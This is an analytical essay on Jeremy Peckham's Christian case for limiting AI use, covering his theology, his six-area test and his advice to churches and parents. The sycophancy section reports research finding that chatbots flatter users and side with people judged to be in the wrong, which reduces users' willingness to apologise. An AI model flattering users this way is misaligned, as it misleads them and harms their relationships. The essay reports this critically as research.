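# Jeremy Peckham's theological case for limits on AI use and his guidance for Christians

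## Who Jeremy Peckham is and why he wants limits on AI

Jeremy Peckham is a British technology entrepreneur and former researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). He argues from Christian theology that some uses of AI make people less able to reflect the character of God, and that Christians, developers and governments should limit those uses. He began as a government scientist at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, then joined the software company Logica, where he directed SUNDIAL, a five-year, 20-million-euro European research project on getting computers to understand speech and hold a dialogue. According to the Religious Freedom & Business Foundation's *AI & Faith Presentation by Jeremy Peckham 29 April* (2025), he founded his first company in 1993 through a management buy-out based on Logica's AI technology, and listed it on the London Stock Exchange in 1996. He is also a lay teacher in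 the church, has served as a deacon and an elder, and in 2009 founded a charity that trains pastors in rural Kenya.

The Christian publisher IVP released Peckham's book *Masters or Slaves? AI and the Future of Humanity* in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT launched. The economist and theologian Nicoleta Acatrinei outlines its twelve chapters in a review, AI and Faith's *Masters or Slaves?*. Chapters 1 to 3 cover the history of AI and Peckham's view that technology is not neutral. Chapter 4 is about the image of God, the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his own likeness. Chapters 5 to 10 each discuss one risk, and chapters 11 and 12 set out a response, including a Christian manifesto. Eddy Wu, an IT manager and doctoral student at a Baptist seminary, lists the risks in another review, Wu (2021), *Book Reviews*: people hand decisions to algorithms, grow attached to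 chatbots and digital assistants, trade freedom for convenience, leave moral responsibility to machines such as self-driving cars, lose their work, and lose touch with reality in games and virtual worlds.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, Peckham's reasoning runs like this:

1. Technology is not neutral in its effects on people, because designers build values into it and because users are fallible.
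2. Humans bear God's image in what they are, in what God charges them to do and in how they relate to him and to one another.
3. God calls Christians to have that image renewed in them, so that they become more like Christ.
4. Some uses of AI hinder this renewal.
5. Christians should therefore limit those uses, and to prefer convenience to the calling is idolatry.

The fourth step is a factual claim that Peckham has to establish separately for each application of AI. He does so by asking how the application affects six areas of human life. In *Children and AI*, Peckham (2026) says he is "certainly not advocating that we give up technology".

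Acatrinei objects mainly to the order of Peckham's argument. He takes faith in God as given and measures AI against the image of God from the start, so a reader without that faith has little reason to go on. She would begin with the problems that AI causes and end with the image of God as an answer to them. She also finds the book heavily weighted towards risk. Her order would probably win Peckham a wider audience, but his argument would still need the theology. Many secular writers worry about lost skills and shallow friendships. Peckham adds a reason to call such losses a failure of duty towards God, and that reason comes entirely from the image of God.

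### Whether technology is neutral

Peckham, like other technologists, tended to say that a tool is neutral and that only its use is good or bad. He now rejects this view, which he thinks was convenient because it absolved inventors of responsibility for their inventions. In *An Excerpt from Jeremy Peckham's Masters or Slaves?*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that people design and sell technology for a purpose, and the purpose carries values with it. He says those values are rarely purely benign, because research needs profits to fund it. The second is that users are weak, and products that widen their options draw them in through greed, vanity, lust, insecurity and anger.

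Peckham borrows his argument about the weakness of users from the philosopher David Morrow, whose version does not depend on a doctrine of sin. Morrow argues that technology can favour short-sighted choices, which Peckham illustrates with a person who spends an hour online instead of practising an instrument. It can also create problems of collective behaviour. Factory ships can empty a sea whose fish stocks would barely shrink if people fished with rods, even though the fishermen are no greedier than before. In both cases, the technology changes behaviour by changing how easy an option is.

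The gun is Peckham's clearest example of values in design. He accepts that somebody could use a gun as a doorstop, but its makers built it to take life, and it gives a criminal or disturbed person more ways to do evil. The mechanical clock and the printing press, by contrast, had effects that nobody designed into them. Monks took up early clocks to keep their hours of prayer, but the habit of timekeeping spread, and the historian David Landes credits the clock with a civilisation attentive to productivity. The press carried Luther's complaints across Europe and gave ordinary people the Bible in their own languages, but it also helped to bring on violence that Luther did not want.

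Two of the three examples give little support to the claim that makers' values shape the outcome. They are better evidence for a point Peckham quotes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, that technologies reshape the activities they are supposed to aid, whatever anyone intended. Winner also answers the objection that you can always switch a technology off. You can switch off your own television, but you still live among people whose talk and habits television has formed. This matters for Peckham's case because it means that private abstinence will not be enough.

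The printing press is also a somewhat difficult case for Peckham. He cites Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot who in 1492 defended copying by hand against printing, partly because copying takes more diligence and industry. This is an argument from formation, the gradual shaping of a person by what they repeatedly do, and it closely resembles Peckham's own worry about people who let a machine write for them. Yet Peckham calls the spread of vernacular Bibles "surely a good outcome". A tool can be worth having even if it weakens a worthwhile discipline, so showing that AI weakens some discipline doesn't settle whether people should refuse it.

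Peckham appears to contradict himself in the same chapter. He writes that an artefact "possesses no inherent values or moral agency", but also that a gun "comes laden with the values and world view of its creators". The two statements are compatible if "values" means something different in each. A gun has no values of its own because it cannot want or choose anything, or be held responsible for a death. But its makers had a purpose, and they gave it a shape that makes killing easy and most other jobs awkward. "Laden with values" then means that a tool has a tendency that comes from its makers' purposes.

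Even so, "no inherent values" is a careless phrase, because a gun's tendency is in the gun itself and remains when the gun changes hands or its maker dies. Peckham would do better to say that tools have tendencies but no responsibility. That would keep blame with people, which he wants for other reasons, while still denying that only how a tool is used matters.

Other evangelical writers have reached much the same position while describing technology in opposite terms. Jason Thacker, an American ethicist, called technology "amoral" in a 2020 book, while Thacker (2024) describes it as "value-laden and never neutral". Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an essay on a site that also carries Peckham's work, quotes Thacker's earlier line with approval and then concludes that technology is never neutral. These writers disagree less than their wording suggests, since hardly anyone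 in this debate thinks that a machine can sin or that design makes no difference.

The premise is sound in a modest form, but it is very broad. If every tool has tendencies, so does a toaster, which Peckham says "hardly affects what it means to be a human being". To identify the tools that need limits, he has to say what being human involves.

### What a tool could do to the image of God

In Genesis 1:26 God says, "Let us make man in our image". Theologians have long disagreed about what this means. In *Made in His image*, an article based partly on the book, Peckham (2023) sorts their answers into three views.

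The oldest view is that the image of God lies in what humans are. Tertullian identified it with free will, and Augustine with memory, intelligence and will. Peckham's list includes moral freedom and the ability to reason. A second view, which gained ground in the twentieth century, is that the image lies in what humans do. Ancient kings put up statues to remind subjects who ruled them, and on this reading God sets humans over creation as his deputies, to work in it and look after it. The third view starts from the plural "us" in Genesis 1:26 and finds the image in relationship, above all in love of God and neighbour.

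Peckham keeps all three. He says that the second complements the first, so a deputy who shares some of the king's qualities ought to display them. Christians have a further reason to do so, because Paul tells the Colossians that they are to be renewed after the image of their creator. Peckham concludes that whenever people mirror God less well, it is "an affront to God". Christ Over All's *Masters or Slaves* (2024), a podcast interview with him and Daniel Cochrane, has a segment titled "Diminishing the Image of God is a Sin".

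John Kilner, a theologian at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School, thinks nothing can diminish the image of God in people. In *Humanity in God's Image*, Kilner (2010) looked for biblical passages which teach that sin has damaged or destroyed the image, and reported that there are none. He admits that he had taught the opposite himself, as Augustine, Luther and Calvin did. The mistake, he says, is to confuse the person with the image. An elephant that rolls in mud changes colour but is still a mammal, and in the same way sin changes people for the worse but they remain in God's image. He adds that the Bible never explains the image as a set of capacities, functions or relationships, the three headings under which Peckham discusses it.

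Kilner is not writing about AI, but his point matters because Genesis 9:6 forbids murder on the grounds that God made humans in his image. If the image consisted of abilities, people with fewer abilities would seem to have less of it, and a weaker claim to protection. Thacker applies the same thought to technology in Radical's *Why Christians Should Care about Artificial Intelligence*, where he treats the image as a status that God gives and that does not depend on usefulness. On this view, no chatbot can take that status away, and Peckham is mistaken when he asks what technology "may be doing to the image of God in us".

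Peckham can answer this objection mostly from his own text. He also cites Genesis 9:6 and says there is no hint that the Fall, the first human sin, destroyed the image of God in people. He thinks their mirroring of God is what can shrink. He can therefore distinguish between having the image, which is secure, and reflecting it, which people do well or badly. In Patheos' *What Is the "Image of God" in Man?*, the theologian Roger Olson traces a similar idea, that sin damages one aspect of the image and leaves another untouched, to Irenaeus in the early church and Emil Brunner in the twentieth century.

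Kilner's own account comes close to this. In Credo Magazine's *Idolatry and the Imago Dei*, he describes being in God's image as having a special connection with God and being intended to reflect him. The connection and the intention remain intact, though people largely fail to live up to what God intends. Peckham could adopt this wording and lose almost nothing. AI would then threaten people's reflection of God but not their worth.

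Peckham would still need to defend the claim that drafting one's own report is part of reflecting God. He grants in *Children and AI* that the Bible nowhere defines the image of God, so this claim adds something to the text. The New Testament explicitly requires love, patience and self-control of Christians, which makes the case for them easier than the case for mental effort or creativity as such. Peckham's objections to AI companions therefore have stronger theological support than his objections to AI writing tools.

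Peckham's charge of idolatry is easier to defend when applied to years of AI use than to a single act. In Christ Over All's *Imitating Christ in an Age of AI*, a later article, he defines idolatry as valuing anything more than God, and asks whether someone who has an AI app write a prayer or a story is not valuing convenience above faithful witness. But a tired parent who reads a prayer out of a book has also chosen convenience, and few Christians would call that idolatry. Kilner's test is whether something takes God's place as the standard of a person's life, the thing he or she treasures and trusts. A single shortcut rarely does that, though years of shortcuts might. Peckham (2023) makes this more defensible claim in *Chat GPT*, where he warns that unchecked use of some applications will "eventually" lead to idolatry.

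### Whether AI thinks

In a friendly review, Wu rates the technical foundation of *Masters or Slaves?* above that of comparable Christian books by Thacker and John Lennox. His main criticism is that Peckham goes straight to the effects of AI without explaining what kind of thing it is. Wu thinks a fuller explanation of AI would have made Peckham's critique stronger.

In *Chat GPT*, published in August 2023, Peckham wrote that chatbots have "no intelligence at all". He called them "stochastic parrots", programs that match statistical patterns and generate output from what people have already said. His argument depends on abduction, which is inference from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor reasons this way from symptoms to a disease. Citing Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Peckham holds that human reasoning needs abduction as well as deduction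 and induction, and that nobody can encode abduction because nobody has a theory of it.

The argument was weak even in 2023. A system that lacked one of three kinds of reasoning would still have the other two. The argument also infers "no ability" from "no theory", which assumes that engineers must write down a theory of an ability before a machine can have it. Nobody wrote down a theory of fluent conversation either. Developers produced it by training models on huge amounts of text and refining them with human feedback, as Peckham himself explains a few paragraphs later.

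That claim is now out of date. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so a defender of Peckham might credit him, but "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude could not have been parroting an existing proof, because mathematicians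 had failed to find one for more than a century and a half.

A finished proof is deductive, but the search for one also involves a good deal of abduction, since the searcher must guess which unproved statement would account for the result. Claude could hardly have done that search by deduction alone. The phrase "no intelligence at all" is false as a statement about what AI can do.

Peckham could instead use "intelligence" to mean something that only a soul has. In *Made in His image*, he suggests that people who believe in a soul distinct from the body will find it easier to believe that nobody can ever build general AI. No theorem counts against him if he uses the word this way, and no proof shows that Claude is conscious. But his claim would then be about metaphysics, and readers couldn't use it to predict which tasks a machine will fail at.

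Part of his case depends on the false claim. He counts reasoning among the attributes that make humans like God and set them apart, and that distinction looks less secure once machines can reason. Kilner and Thacker are useful to him here, because a status given by God doesn't require humans to be the only ones who reason. His complaint that people fool themselves when they say AI reasons has also lost much of its force, although the same complaint about a chatbot's friendship has not. In the later article for Christ Over All, he criticizes government safety institutes for attending to "imagined future risks" from advanced AI, a judgement that is easier to make for someone who thinks no machine can be intelligent.

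Most of the argument does not depend on it. Tools shape their users whether or not they can think. Someone who stops composing prayers loses the practice, however capable the replacement is. Peckham takes moral agency to mean choosing between right and wrong and answering for the choice. This differs from skill, and being able to prove a theorem does not make a system answerable for anything. Peckham wrote in 2023 that the danger was less that these systems are intelligent than that people think they are. He expected the systems to become more impressive and people to rely on them more.

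As AI improves, Christians give up more by following Peckham's advice. To illustrate how unreliable chatbots were, he cited tests in which 18 models gave truthful answers only 25% of the time on average. Christians who declined that help gave up very little, but those who decline it at the end of 2026 may be giving up a great deal. Since Peckham can no longer argue that AI works badly, he has to persuade them by explaining what using it does to people.

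## His test for accepting or refusing a use of AI

Peckham uses a four-step test to decide which of an AI tool's effects on its users call for limits. The user asks what the tool gives and what it takes away, checks the use against six areas of human life, judges how risky it is, and then accepts, limits or avoids it. *Is ChatGPT really your friend?* (Peckham, 2024) explains most of this test for churchgoers who are deciding whether to use AI tools.

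### What a tool gives and what it takes away

Peckham starts by asking what a technology does for us and what it does to us. He then asks why we are using it instead of something else. In *Children and AI*, he asks more specifically why we would use AI instead of our own brain or another human being. He finds the benefits easy to list, because AI tools are quick and convenient for anything from a shopping list to an essay, but the losses take more thought. He quotes the media critic Neil Postman, who called technological change a "Faustian bargain" but accepted that the advantage may be worth the loss.

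Peckham also draws on the American philosopher Don Ihde, who held that technology both amplifies and reduces. A telescope shows you distant planets but narrows your field of view. Peckham's example is ChatGPT, which may widen access to knowledge while weakening critical thinking and the ability to tell what is true.

Peckham accepts the telescope even though it narrows the user's view, so a reduction alone can't be enough to reject a tool. He could have made more of how this example differs from his other one, the loss of critical thinking. The view is narrow only while someone is looking through the telescope, but a person who has lost the habit of critical thinking doesn't regain it by closing the app. Since Peckham cares about formation, he would do well to ask early on whether a loss outlasts the use.

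### The six areas

Peckham derives the six areas from the image of God and discusses one in each of chapters 5 to 10 of the book. The reasons in the table come mostly from *Made in His image*, where he sets out the basis for the test.

| Area | Why it matters, on Peckham's account | A use that worries him |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and creativity | God reasons and creates | ChatGPT writes a story or an email |
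| Relationships | God made people to love him and one another | People grow attached to chatbots |
| Moral agency | God gave Adam and Eve freedom to choose | A self-driving car takes over moral choices |
| Work | God gave Adam a garden to tend before the Fall | Machines take people's jobs |
| Privacy and freedom | Love means nothing without freedom to choose | A state watches its citizens |
| Truth and reality | God speaks the truth, and truth conforms to fact | A chatbot makes things up |

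Privacy has the least support. *Made in His image* argues for moral freedom at some length but not for privacy. Peckham could connect the two by saying that people choose less freely when they know someone is watching.

A bigger gap is that Peckham doesn't say how much harm in one area would outweigh a benefit, and he seems undecided about whether to weigh them at all. He talks about balancing gains against losses, which suggests that a large enough gain could justify a loss. But he also writes that people who use a statistical tool for creative work "abdicate" their responsibility to bear God's image, a failure that a benefit such as saving an hour would hardly excuse.

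The book may partly reconcile the two. According to a bookseller's description, it sorts AI applications by the challenge they pose to being human, then uses a "virtue approach" to decide how to respond. Virtue ethics judges choices by the character they express and form, so a habit would count for more than a single use.

### From a locked phone to mass surveillance

In his article for Christ Over All, Peckham places uses of AI on a spectrum of risk. Using face recognition to unlock a phone is at the low end, and he thinks it has no effect on how faithfully anyone reflects Christ. A state's use of the same technology for mass surveillance, which infringes people's freedom, privacy and autonomy, is at the high end. Peckham is clearly judging how the technology is used rather than the technology itself.

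He also points out that you can decline to unlock your phone with your face but can't decline state surveillance. In this pair of cases, the harmful use is also the one people can't refuse. But people freely choose most of the uses that worry him, such as ChatGPT, which shape them anyway. For these he wants users to consider how the tool will change their behaviour over time, and how their use will affect other people and their view of Christ. The responses he suggests include finding a more human way to do the task, limiting the use and avoiding it.

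Peckham's low-risk case, unlocking a phone with face recognition, is less clear than it looks. He complains that companies make their platforms "frictionless" so that people will use them more, and face recognition removes a little friction many times a day. The effect is probably slight, and it would be odd for a Christian to insist on a passcode. But if Peckham means "no impact" literally, he has overlooked that easier unlocking may lead people to use their phones more.

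### Extending and replacing

Peckham's rule of thumb is that AI should extend human abilities rather than replace them. He approves of surgical robots, which can be more precise than a surgeon's hand, and of robots that find and neutralise mines. Machine learning can pick out patterns that point to fraud or a cyberattack, and it could speed up research such as drug discovery by doing work that would take people far too long. He also includes prosthetics and other assistive technology for disabled people, and "digital twins", virtual models that engineers use to improve things like wind turbines.

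Taken literally, the rule would exclude some of these. A mine-clearing robot is meant to replace the person who would otherwise go into the minefield. Peckham must mean that AI should not replace the activities in which people reflect God. Even that needs qualifying, because a soldier who clears mines shows courage and love of neighbour, and nobody thinks this is a good reason to send him instead of a robot. Peckham's approval of the robot makes sense only if saving a life can outweigh the loss of a chance to be brave.

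The rule can't replace the six areas, because anyone applying it already has to know which activities matter and what could justify giving one up.

### The manifesto

The book's last chapter, "A Christian manifesto", consists of propositions about AI. Reviewers and endorsers describe what the propositions are about but do not quote them.

In her review for AI and Faith, Acatrinei calls the manifesto "a kind of 10 commandments", as a comparison rather than a count of its points. She reports that the last two chapters propose action on all six areas and add idolatry as a concern. Wu, in *Book Reviews*, describes the manifesto as brief and says it covers AI research as well as use. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, the American pastor Josh Moody says it encourages people to put up barriers around some uses and some development of AI. None of the three mentions a ranking of the six areas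 or advice for when they conflict.

### A church that uses ChatGPT

Peckham applies his questions to churches that use ChatGPT, or a Christian product built on it, to write prayers or outline sermons. *AI Sermons?* (Anderson, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which nearly two thirds of church leaders used AI tools to prepare sermons. The tools included Grammarly, which many people use to correct grammar, so the share who let AI draft a sermon may be much lower.

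Peckham's first complaint is about thinking and creativity. The minister stops using his imagination to save time, and the words have no proper author, because ChatGPT can't mean them and the minister didn't think of them. The complaint is strong against a minister who reads out the text unchanged and lets the congregation assume he wrote it. It is weaker if he rewrites half of it or says where it came from.

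AI damages relationships most directly in prayer, which is itself a way of relating to God. Peckham asks whether an app that writes a prayer replaces seeking words from the Holy Spirit. In *AI, humanity and Christian ministry*, he adds that Jesus taught a small group of disciples in person and sometimes moved on when a crowd was looking for him. The church also loses something, because nobody asks the member who might have written the prayer. As with AI companions, Peckham's case is strongest when he argues from love.

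Peckham makes two claims about moral agency that don't fit together well. He says that people who hand over a cognitive task give the machine a kind of agency by proxy, but also that nobody can delegate moral agency to a thing that cannot think or choose. His own example supports the second claim, since a judge held a Canadian airline liable after its chatbot gave a passenger false information about bereavement travel. A minister is likewise responsible for a sermon that ChatGPT drafted, which is a good reason to check the draft but not a reason to refuse it.

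Peckham says little about work in this example. His view that work has dignity applies equally to preparing sermons and to visiting the sick, which a minister might do with a free afternoon. When he asks whether God cares more about people using their brains or about "freeing up time", he doesn't say what the time would be used for.

Peckham raises copyright under privacy and freedom. Developers trained the models behind these tools on text and images from the internet, some of it copyrighted, and several copyright holders have sued. Using the tools seems to him "rather like singing songs at church without a copyright licence". US courts have not settled whether such training is legal: two California judges found it to be fair use in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal, according to "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026).

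The comparison with unlicensed songs is loose. A church can pay the owner of a song it sings, but a prayer from ChatGPT usually doesn't copy any particular prayer, and the disputed copying took place when the company trained the model. Peckham also doesn't raise the more ordinary problem of privacy, though a minister who wants a prayer for a sick parishioner may type her diagnosis into a company's system.

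Accuracy, which falls under truth and reality, matters more for sermon outlines than for prayers. Peckham cites a test by the research group AlgorithmWatch, which put questions about the 2023 Swiss elections to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly a third of the answers were wrong and another 39% were evasive. The systems tested are now several generations old. Peckham also argues that a chatbot distorts what God revealed by blending biblical texts into an answer that nobody can trace to a source, an objection that doesn't depend on error rates. But preachers blend and paraphrase texts too, and a chatbot that cited chapter and verse would meet much of this objection.

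Peckham would rather churches didn't use ChatGPT for prayers or sermon outlines. The six areas support his objection to a prayer that nobody in the church has thought about or meant. For a sermon outline, they support limits rather than refusal, such as the minister studying the passage first, checking every claim and being open about the help.

OpenAI's *How pastor Ben Palka uses ChatGPT to deepen human connections* (2026), a promotional account, describes a milder practice. Palka, a pastor in Washington, D.C., uses ChatGPT as a research partner to get past writer's block, find new insight in a passage and think about how his young congregation may respond to Scripture. This looks like extending an ability, since the judgement remains his. But Peckham also asks why one would use AI and not another person, and Palka could ask some young people in Washington how a passage strikes them.

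### Code, calculators and printed prayers

Peckham is content for AI to check human-written code for possible problems, but he would rather it didn't do the programming. *Wise and Helpful Ways for Christians to Experiment with AI* describes a routine with a similar limit, in which the writer tells an AI tool to spellcheck his articles but not to do a deeper edit.

AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. By Peckham's rule, the programmers there have let it replace a creative activity. They could reply that they have moved on to a different creative activity, because they still decide what a program should do and judge whether it does it. Programmers made a similar move when they stopped writing machine instructions by hand and let compilers produce them.

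It is also hard to see why checking code should be safer than writing it, since finding a subtle fault can take more understanding than writing the line that contains it. Peckham's 2026 wording, that technology should assist people and not take over their cognitive and creative activities, might allow a programmer to direct an AI that writes the code. His stricter rule makes most sense for learners, who may never be able to judge code if they have never written any.

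Peckham doesn't discuss calculators in these articles, so any verdict on them is an inference from his rule. Read strictly, the rule forbids calculators because they replace a cognitive activity. The six areas give a milder result, because a calculator affects only one of them and only a narrow skill within it. By the standard Peckham applies to the toaster, a calculator hardly changes what it means to be human. But if he accepts calculators for that reason, he has to say which kinds of thinking matter, because "cognitive activity" is much too broad.

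Mere Orthodoxy's *How AI Calculators Become Our Companions* suggests another difference between chatbots and calculators. It attributes ChatGPT's success to combining a huge amount of data with the medium of chat, and notes that some people have nicknamed their chatbots. This explains why a chatbot might threaten relationships when a calculator doesn't, but it doesn't support Peckham's concern about thinking. A writing tool with no chat window or personality would be much more like a calculator, so he would need another objection to it.

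Printed prayers are a harder case, and the verdict here is again an inference. Someone who reads a prayer from a book relies on another person's words. If an AI-generated prayer is faulty because the worshipper didn't create it, then so are printed prayers and the Psalms a congregation sings.

Peckham's better reply is about authorship. He says that a chatbot's output, unlike a book, isn't the thoughts of a "single identifiable person". Requiring an identifiable author is too strict, because nobody knows who wrote some of the Psalms, though somebody wrote and meant them. If he relies on authorship and drops the argument from creativity, Peckham can accept printed prayers and reject generated ones. But a minister who corrects a generated prayer and then prays it sincerely has a fair answer to him, since somebody now means it.

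### Whether he gives the benefits enough weight

Acatrinei grants that Peckham recognises the benefits of AI, but she thinks he writes so heavily about the risks that he sounds like a prophet of doom. She suggests "Slaves or Masters" as a better title for the book. She also thinks a writer who attends only to a technology's harms may miss something essential, because people can limit its bad consequences by increasing its benefits as well as by reducing its harms.

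Peckham's approval of surgical robots and AI in drug discovery partly answers this criticism, since it shows that he is not against AI. But these uses benefit health, safety and knowledge, whereas Acatrinei wants him to look for benefits to human nature, such as a higher value on authentic relationships and more meaningful goals in life. The way Peckham asks his questions makes such benefits easy to miss. When he discusses chatbots, he tends to weigh speed and convenience against the image of God, which leaves little doubt about the result.

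He is also sceptical of the economic benefits. He cites US figures showing that productivity rose by 74.4% between 1973 and 2013 while workers' hourly pay rose by only 9.2%. The gap is a fair reason to ask who gains from new technology, but the figures end nine years before ChatGPT's release and don't separate the effect of AI from other influences on wages.

Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* calls AI "a divine gift" for the human work of filling and subduing the earth. This challenges Peckham on his own terms, because he counts acting as God's deputies as part of bearing God's image. Someone might therefore reflect God by using AI well, and might fail to do so by refusing it. Peckham could accept this and keep his test if he asked whether a use strengthens each of the six areas as well as whether it weakens them. A device that speaks for someone who has lost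 their voice would then count as a gain in relationships.

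## His guidance for Christians, parents and churches

Peckham first gives individuals practical advice, mostly in the form of questions. He also asks parents and churches to set an example.

### A table for examining yourself

In *Is ChatGPT really your friend?*, Peckham reprints a table from his book that readers can use to examine themselves in one of the six areas, relationships. The table is about digital assistants such as Alexa, and its four columns run from what a relationship should be to what the reader might do.

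| Column | What Peckham lists in it |
|---|---|
| Marks of real relationships | Love, commitment, kindness, putting others first, encouragement, listening, empathy, intimacy |
| Influence of digital technology and humanlike AI | Abrupt messages, poor attention, less reflection, a preference for something that obeys and never answers back, gender stereotypes, unquestioning acceptance of answers, reliance on the device |
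| How am I being formed? | How much time do I spend in a digital world? Do I prefer to text? Do I listen? What do I expect of others, and what will I give? Can I live without it? |
| What are my choices? | Prefer meeting face to face; use text search and a neutral search engine instead of an assistant; limit use; look for a more human way; avoid |

The third column matters most because it covers Peckham's questions about what the user has come to expect of other people. A man who gives orders all day to a machine that obeys may find his family slow and argumentative. A question about misuse would not reveal this, since someone can use Alexa for years without doing anything wrong with it. Peckham also asks how the user views women, presumably because assistants with female voices do as they are told.

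Peckham's guidance is more a practice of discernment than a list of bans. Only one of the five choices is to avoid the technology altogether, and two people could answer the same questions honestly and choose differently. Someone who texts friends because he dreads talking to them has a reason to cut down, but a housebound woman who uses a voice assistant to call her sister probably doesn't. People also need to ask the questions again as their habits change.

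Peckham says readers can write similar questions for other uses of AI, including unseen systems such as those that check credit or sift job applications. The method fits these systems badly because an applicant can't limit or avoid software that an employer chose, so the fourth column would be almost empty.

Peckham recommends text search because it doesn't pretend to be a person. This advice is also dated, since a search engine may now answer with an AI summary. In *AI and young people's Everyday lives*, Nominet, the registry for .uk web addresses, lists such summaries and voice assistants as the two kinds of AI tool young people in Britain use most.

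### Adults first

In *Children and AI*, published in June 2026, Peckham tells parents, grandparents, teachers and church leaders to look at their own habits before they look at children's. He asks them first to learn what the technology is and what it can do to people, then to review their own use, especially of smartphones, and consider whether it stops them being present with children. He wants them to help children use technology "responsibly and intentionally", for things that assist them, and to show the same restraint themselves. He borrows Neil Postman's phrase "loving resistance" for this attitude, and he doesn't ask families to give up technology.

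Peckham illustrates the need for this with a school in Buenos Aires. Its principal told him that pupils were hard to engage despite a smartphone ban, and that they rushed to get their phones at the end of the day. Peckham and the principal concluded that the children were suffering withdrawal. They may have been, but children also rushed out of school before smartphones existed, and teenagers use their phones to talk to friends. The story is better evidence for his narrower point, that a ban at school does little if nothing changes at home.

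Peckham's advice lacks details such as the age at which a child might start using a chatbot, a limit on hours or a rule about phones in bedrooms. Many parents could use help with this. Nominet reports that only 19% have set rules for their child's use of AI at home and only 13% know where to turn if they are worried about it. Peckham also offers no evidence that children show more restraint when their parents do, though it seems likely.

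Adults' good example can't influence everything a child does in private. Peckham cites a Vodafone survey in which a third of 11- to 16-year-olds said they had told a chatbot something they wouldn't tell their parents, teachers or friends. This may be the best argument for starting with adults, because a parent who has put the phone away can at least hear a child who wants to talk. Peckham admits that this asks a lot of "stretched parents".

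### What flattery does to a quarrel

Peckham's best evidence concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. After he spoke at Reading School, a boy asked him whether AI has a personality, "because it's always happy to see me". Peckham calls this an illusion and traces it to training, in which developers select the answers they prefer. He then quotes *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reported that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. The version in the journal *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 49%.

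That figure comes from a comparison of models' answers with people's. The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The researchers plot the models' results as a difference from that rate, so "50% more" appears to mean 50 percentage points more. If so, the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did, a larger gap than Peckham's readers would assume.

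The experiments on people are more useful to him because they can show cause and effect. In one, 800 adults each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. People also rated the flattering replies better and were more inclined to use the chatbot again.

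Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a neutral chatbot weakens their comparison. One version approved of the user and the other disapproved, so part of the difference may come from people feeling guilty because the chatbot criticized them. The researchers mainly measured what people said they intended to do, right after a single conversation. The participants were American adults with an average age of 38, though Peckham cites the work in an article about children. He also says that people can become addicted to such chatbots, but wanting to use one again falls far short of addiction.

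The findings support better design more directly than any other response. The researchers want developers to look beyond users' immediate satisfaction and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release. The findings also support a limit that Peckham could recommend to any Christian, which is to avoid discussing quarrels with chatbots, or at least to ask for the other person's side, since the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often. None of this is a reason to avoid using AI for tasks such as making a spreadsheet.

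Peckham worries a great deal about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a machine, but a result from Cheng and colleagues complicates this concern. They tested whether flattery was more persuasive in a warm, friendly style than in a machine-like one, and whether it mattered if people thought a human had written the reply. Neither the style nor the supposed author changed how far people were swayed. A Christian who switches from a chatty assistant to a plain one, and always remembers that it is a machine, may therefore gain little protection if the plain one also agrees with everything.

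Participants in the same research often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", which exposes a problem with self-examination. If a chatbot has just reinforced someone's self-righteousness, he is badly placed to judge whether he still listens and empathises. Peckham's table would work better if a spouse or blunt friend also answered the questions in the third column.

### Time spent and loneliness

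To support the claim that chatbots damage relationships, Peckham quotes *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025). They found that people who used a chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This finding is a correlation, although the study was a randomised trial.

The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They did not assign the amount of time, which averaged a little over five minutes a day and reached nearly 28 for the heaviest user. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose month went badly may still have talked to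 ChatGPT more for that reason.

The randomised part of the study gives Peckham little support. The version he quotes reported that voice users did slightly better than text users, though the advantage faded with heavy use. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. Neither version reports that a more humanlike voice made people lonelier. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so their trial can't show whether abstaining would have helped. Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and also spent slightly less time with other people, and the researchers say holidays or the season might explain both changes.

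This is a reason to monitor time spent with a chatbot, as Peckham recommends in his table, but weak evidence for avoiding chatbots altogether. It also provides little evidence about companion apps, since 71.5% of the participants had never used one.

Many young people take personal matters to AI. In surveys that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. These figures support Peckham's sense that the habit is common, but they can't show whether it makes anyone lonelier.

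### What children do with AI

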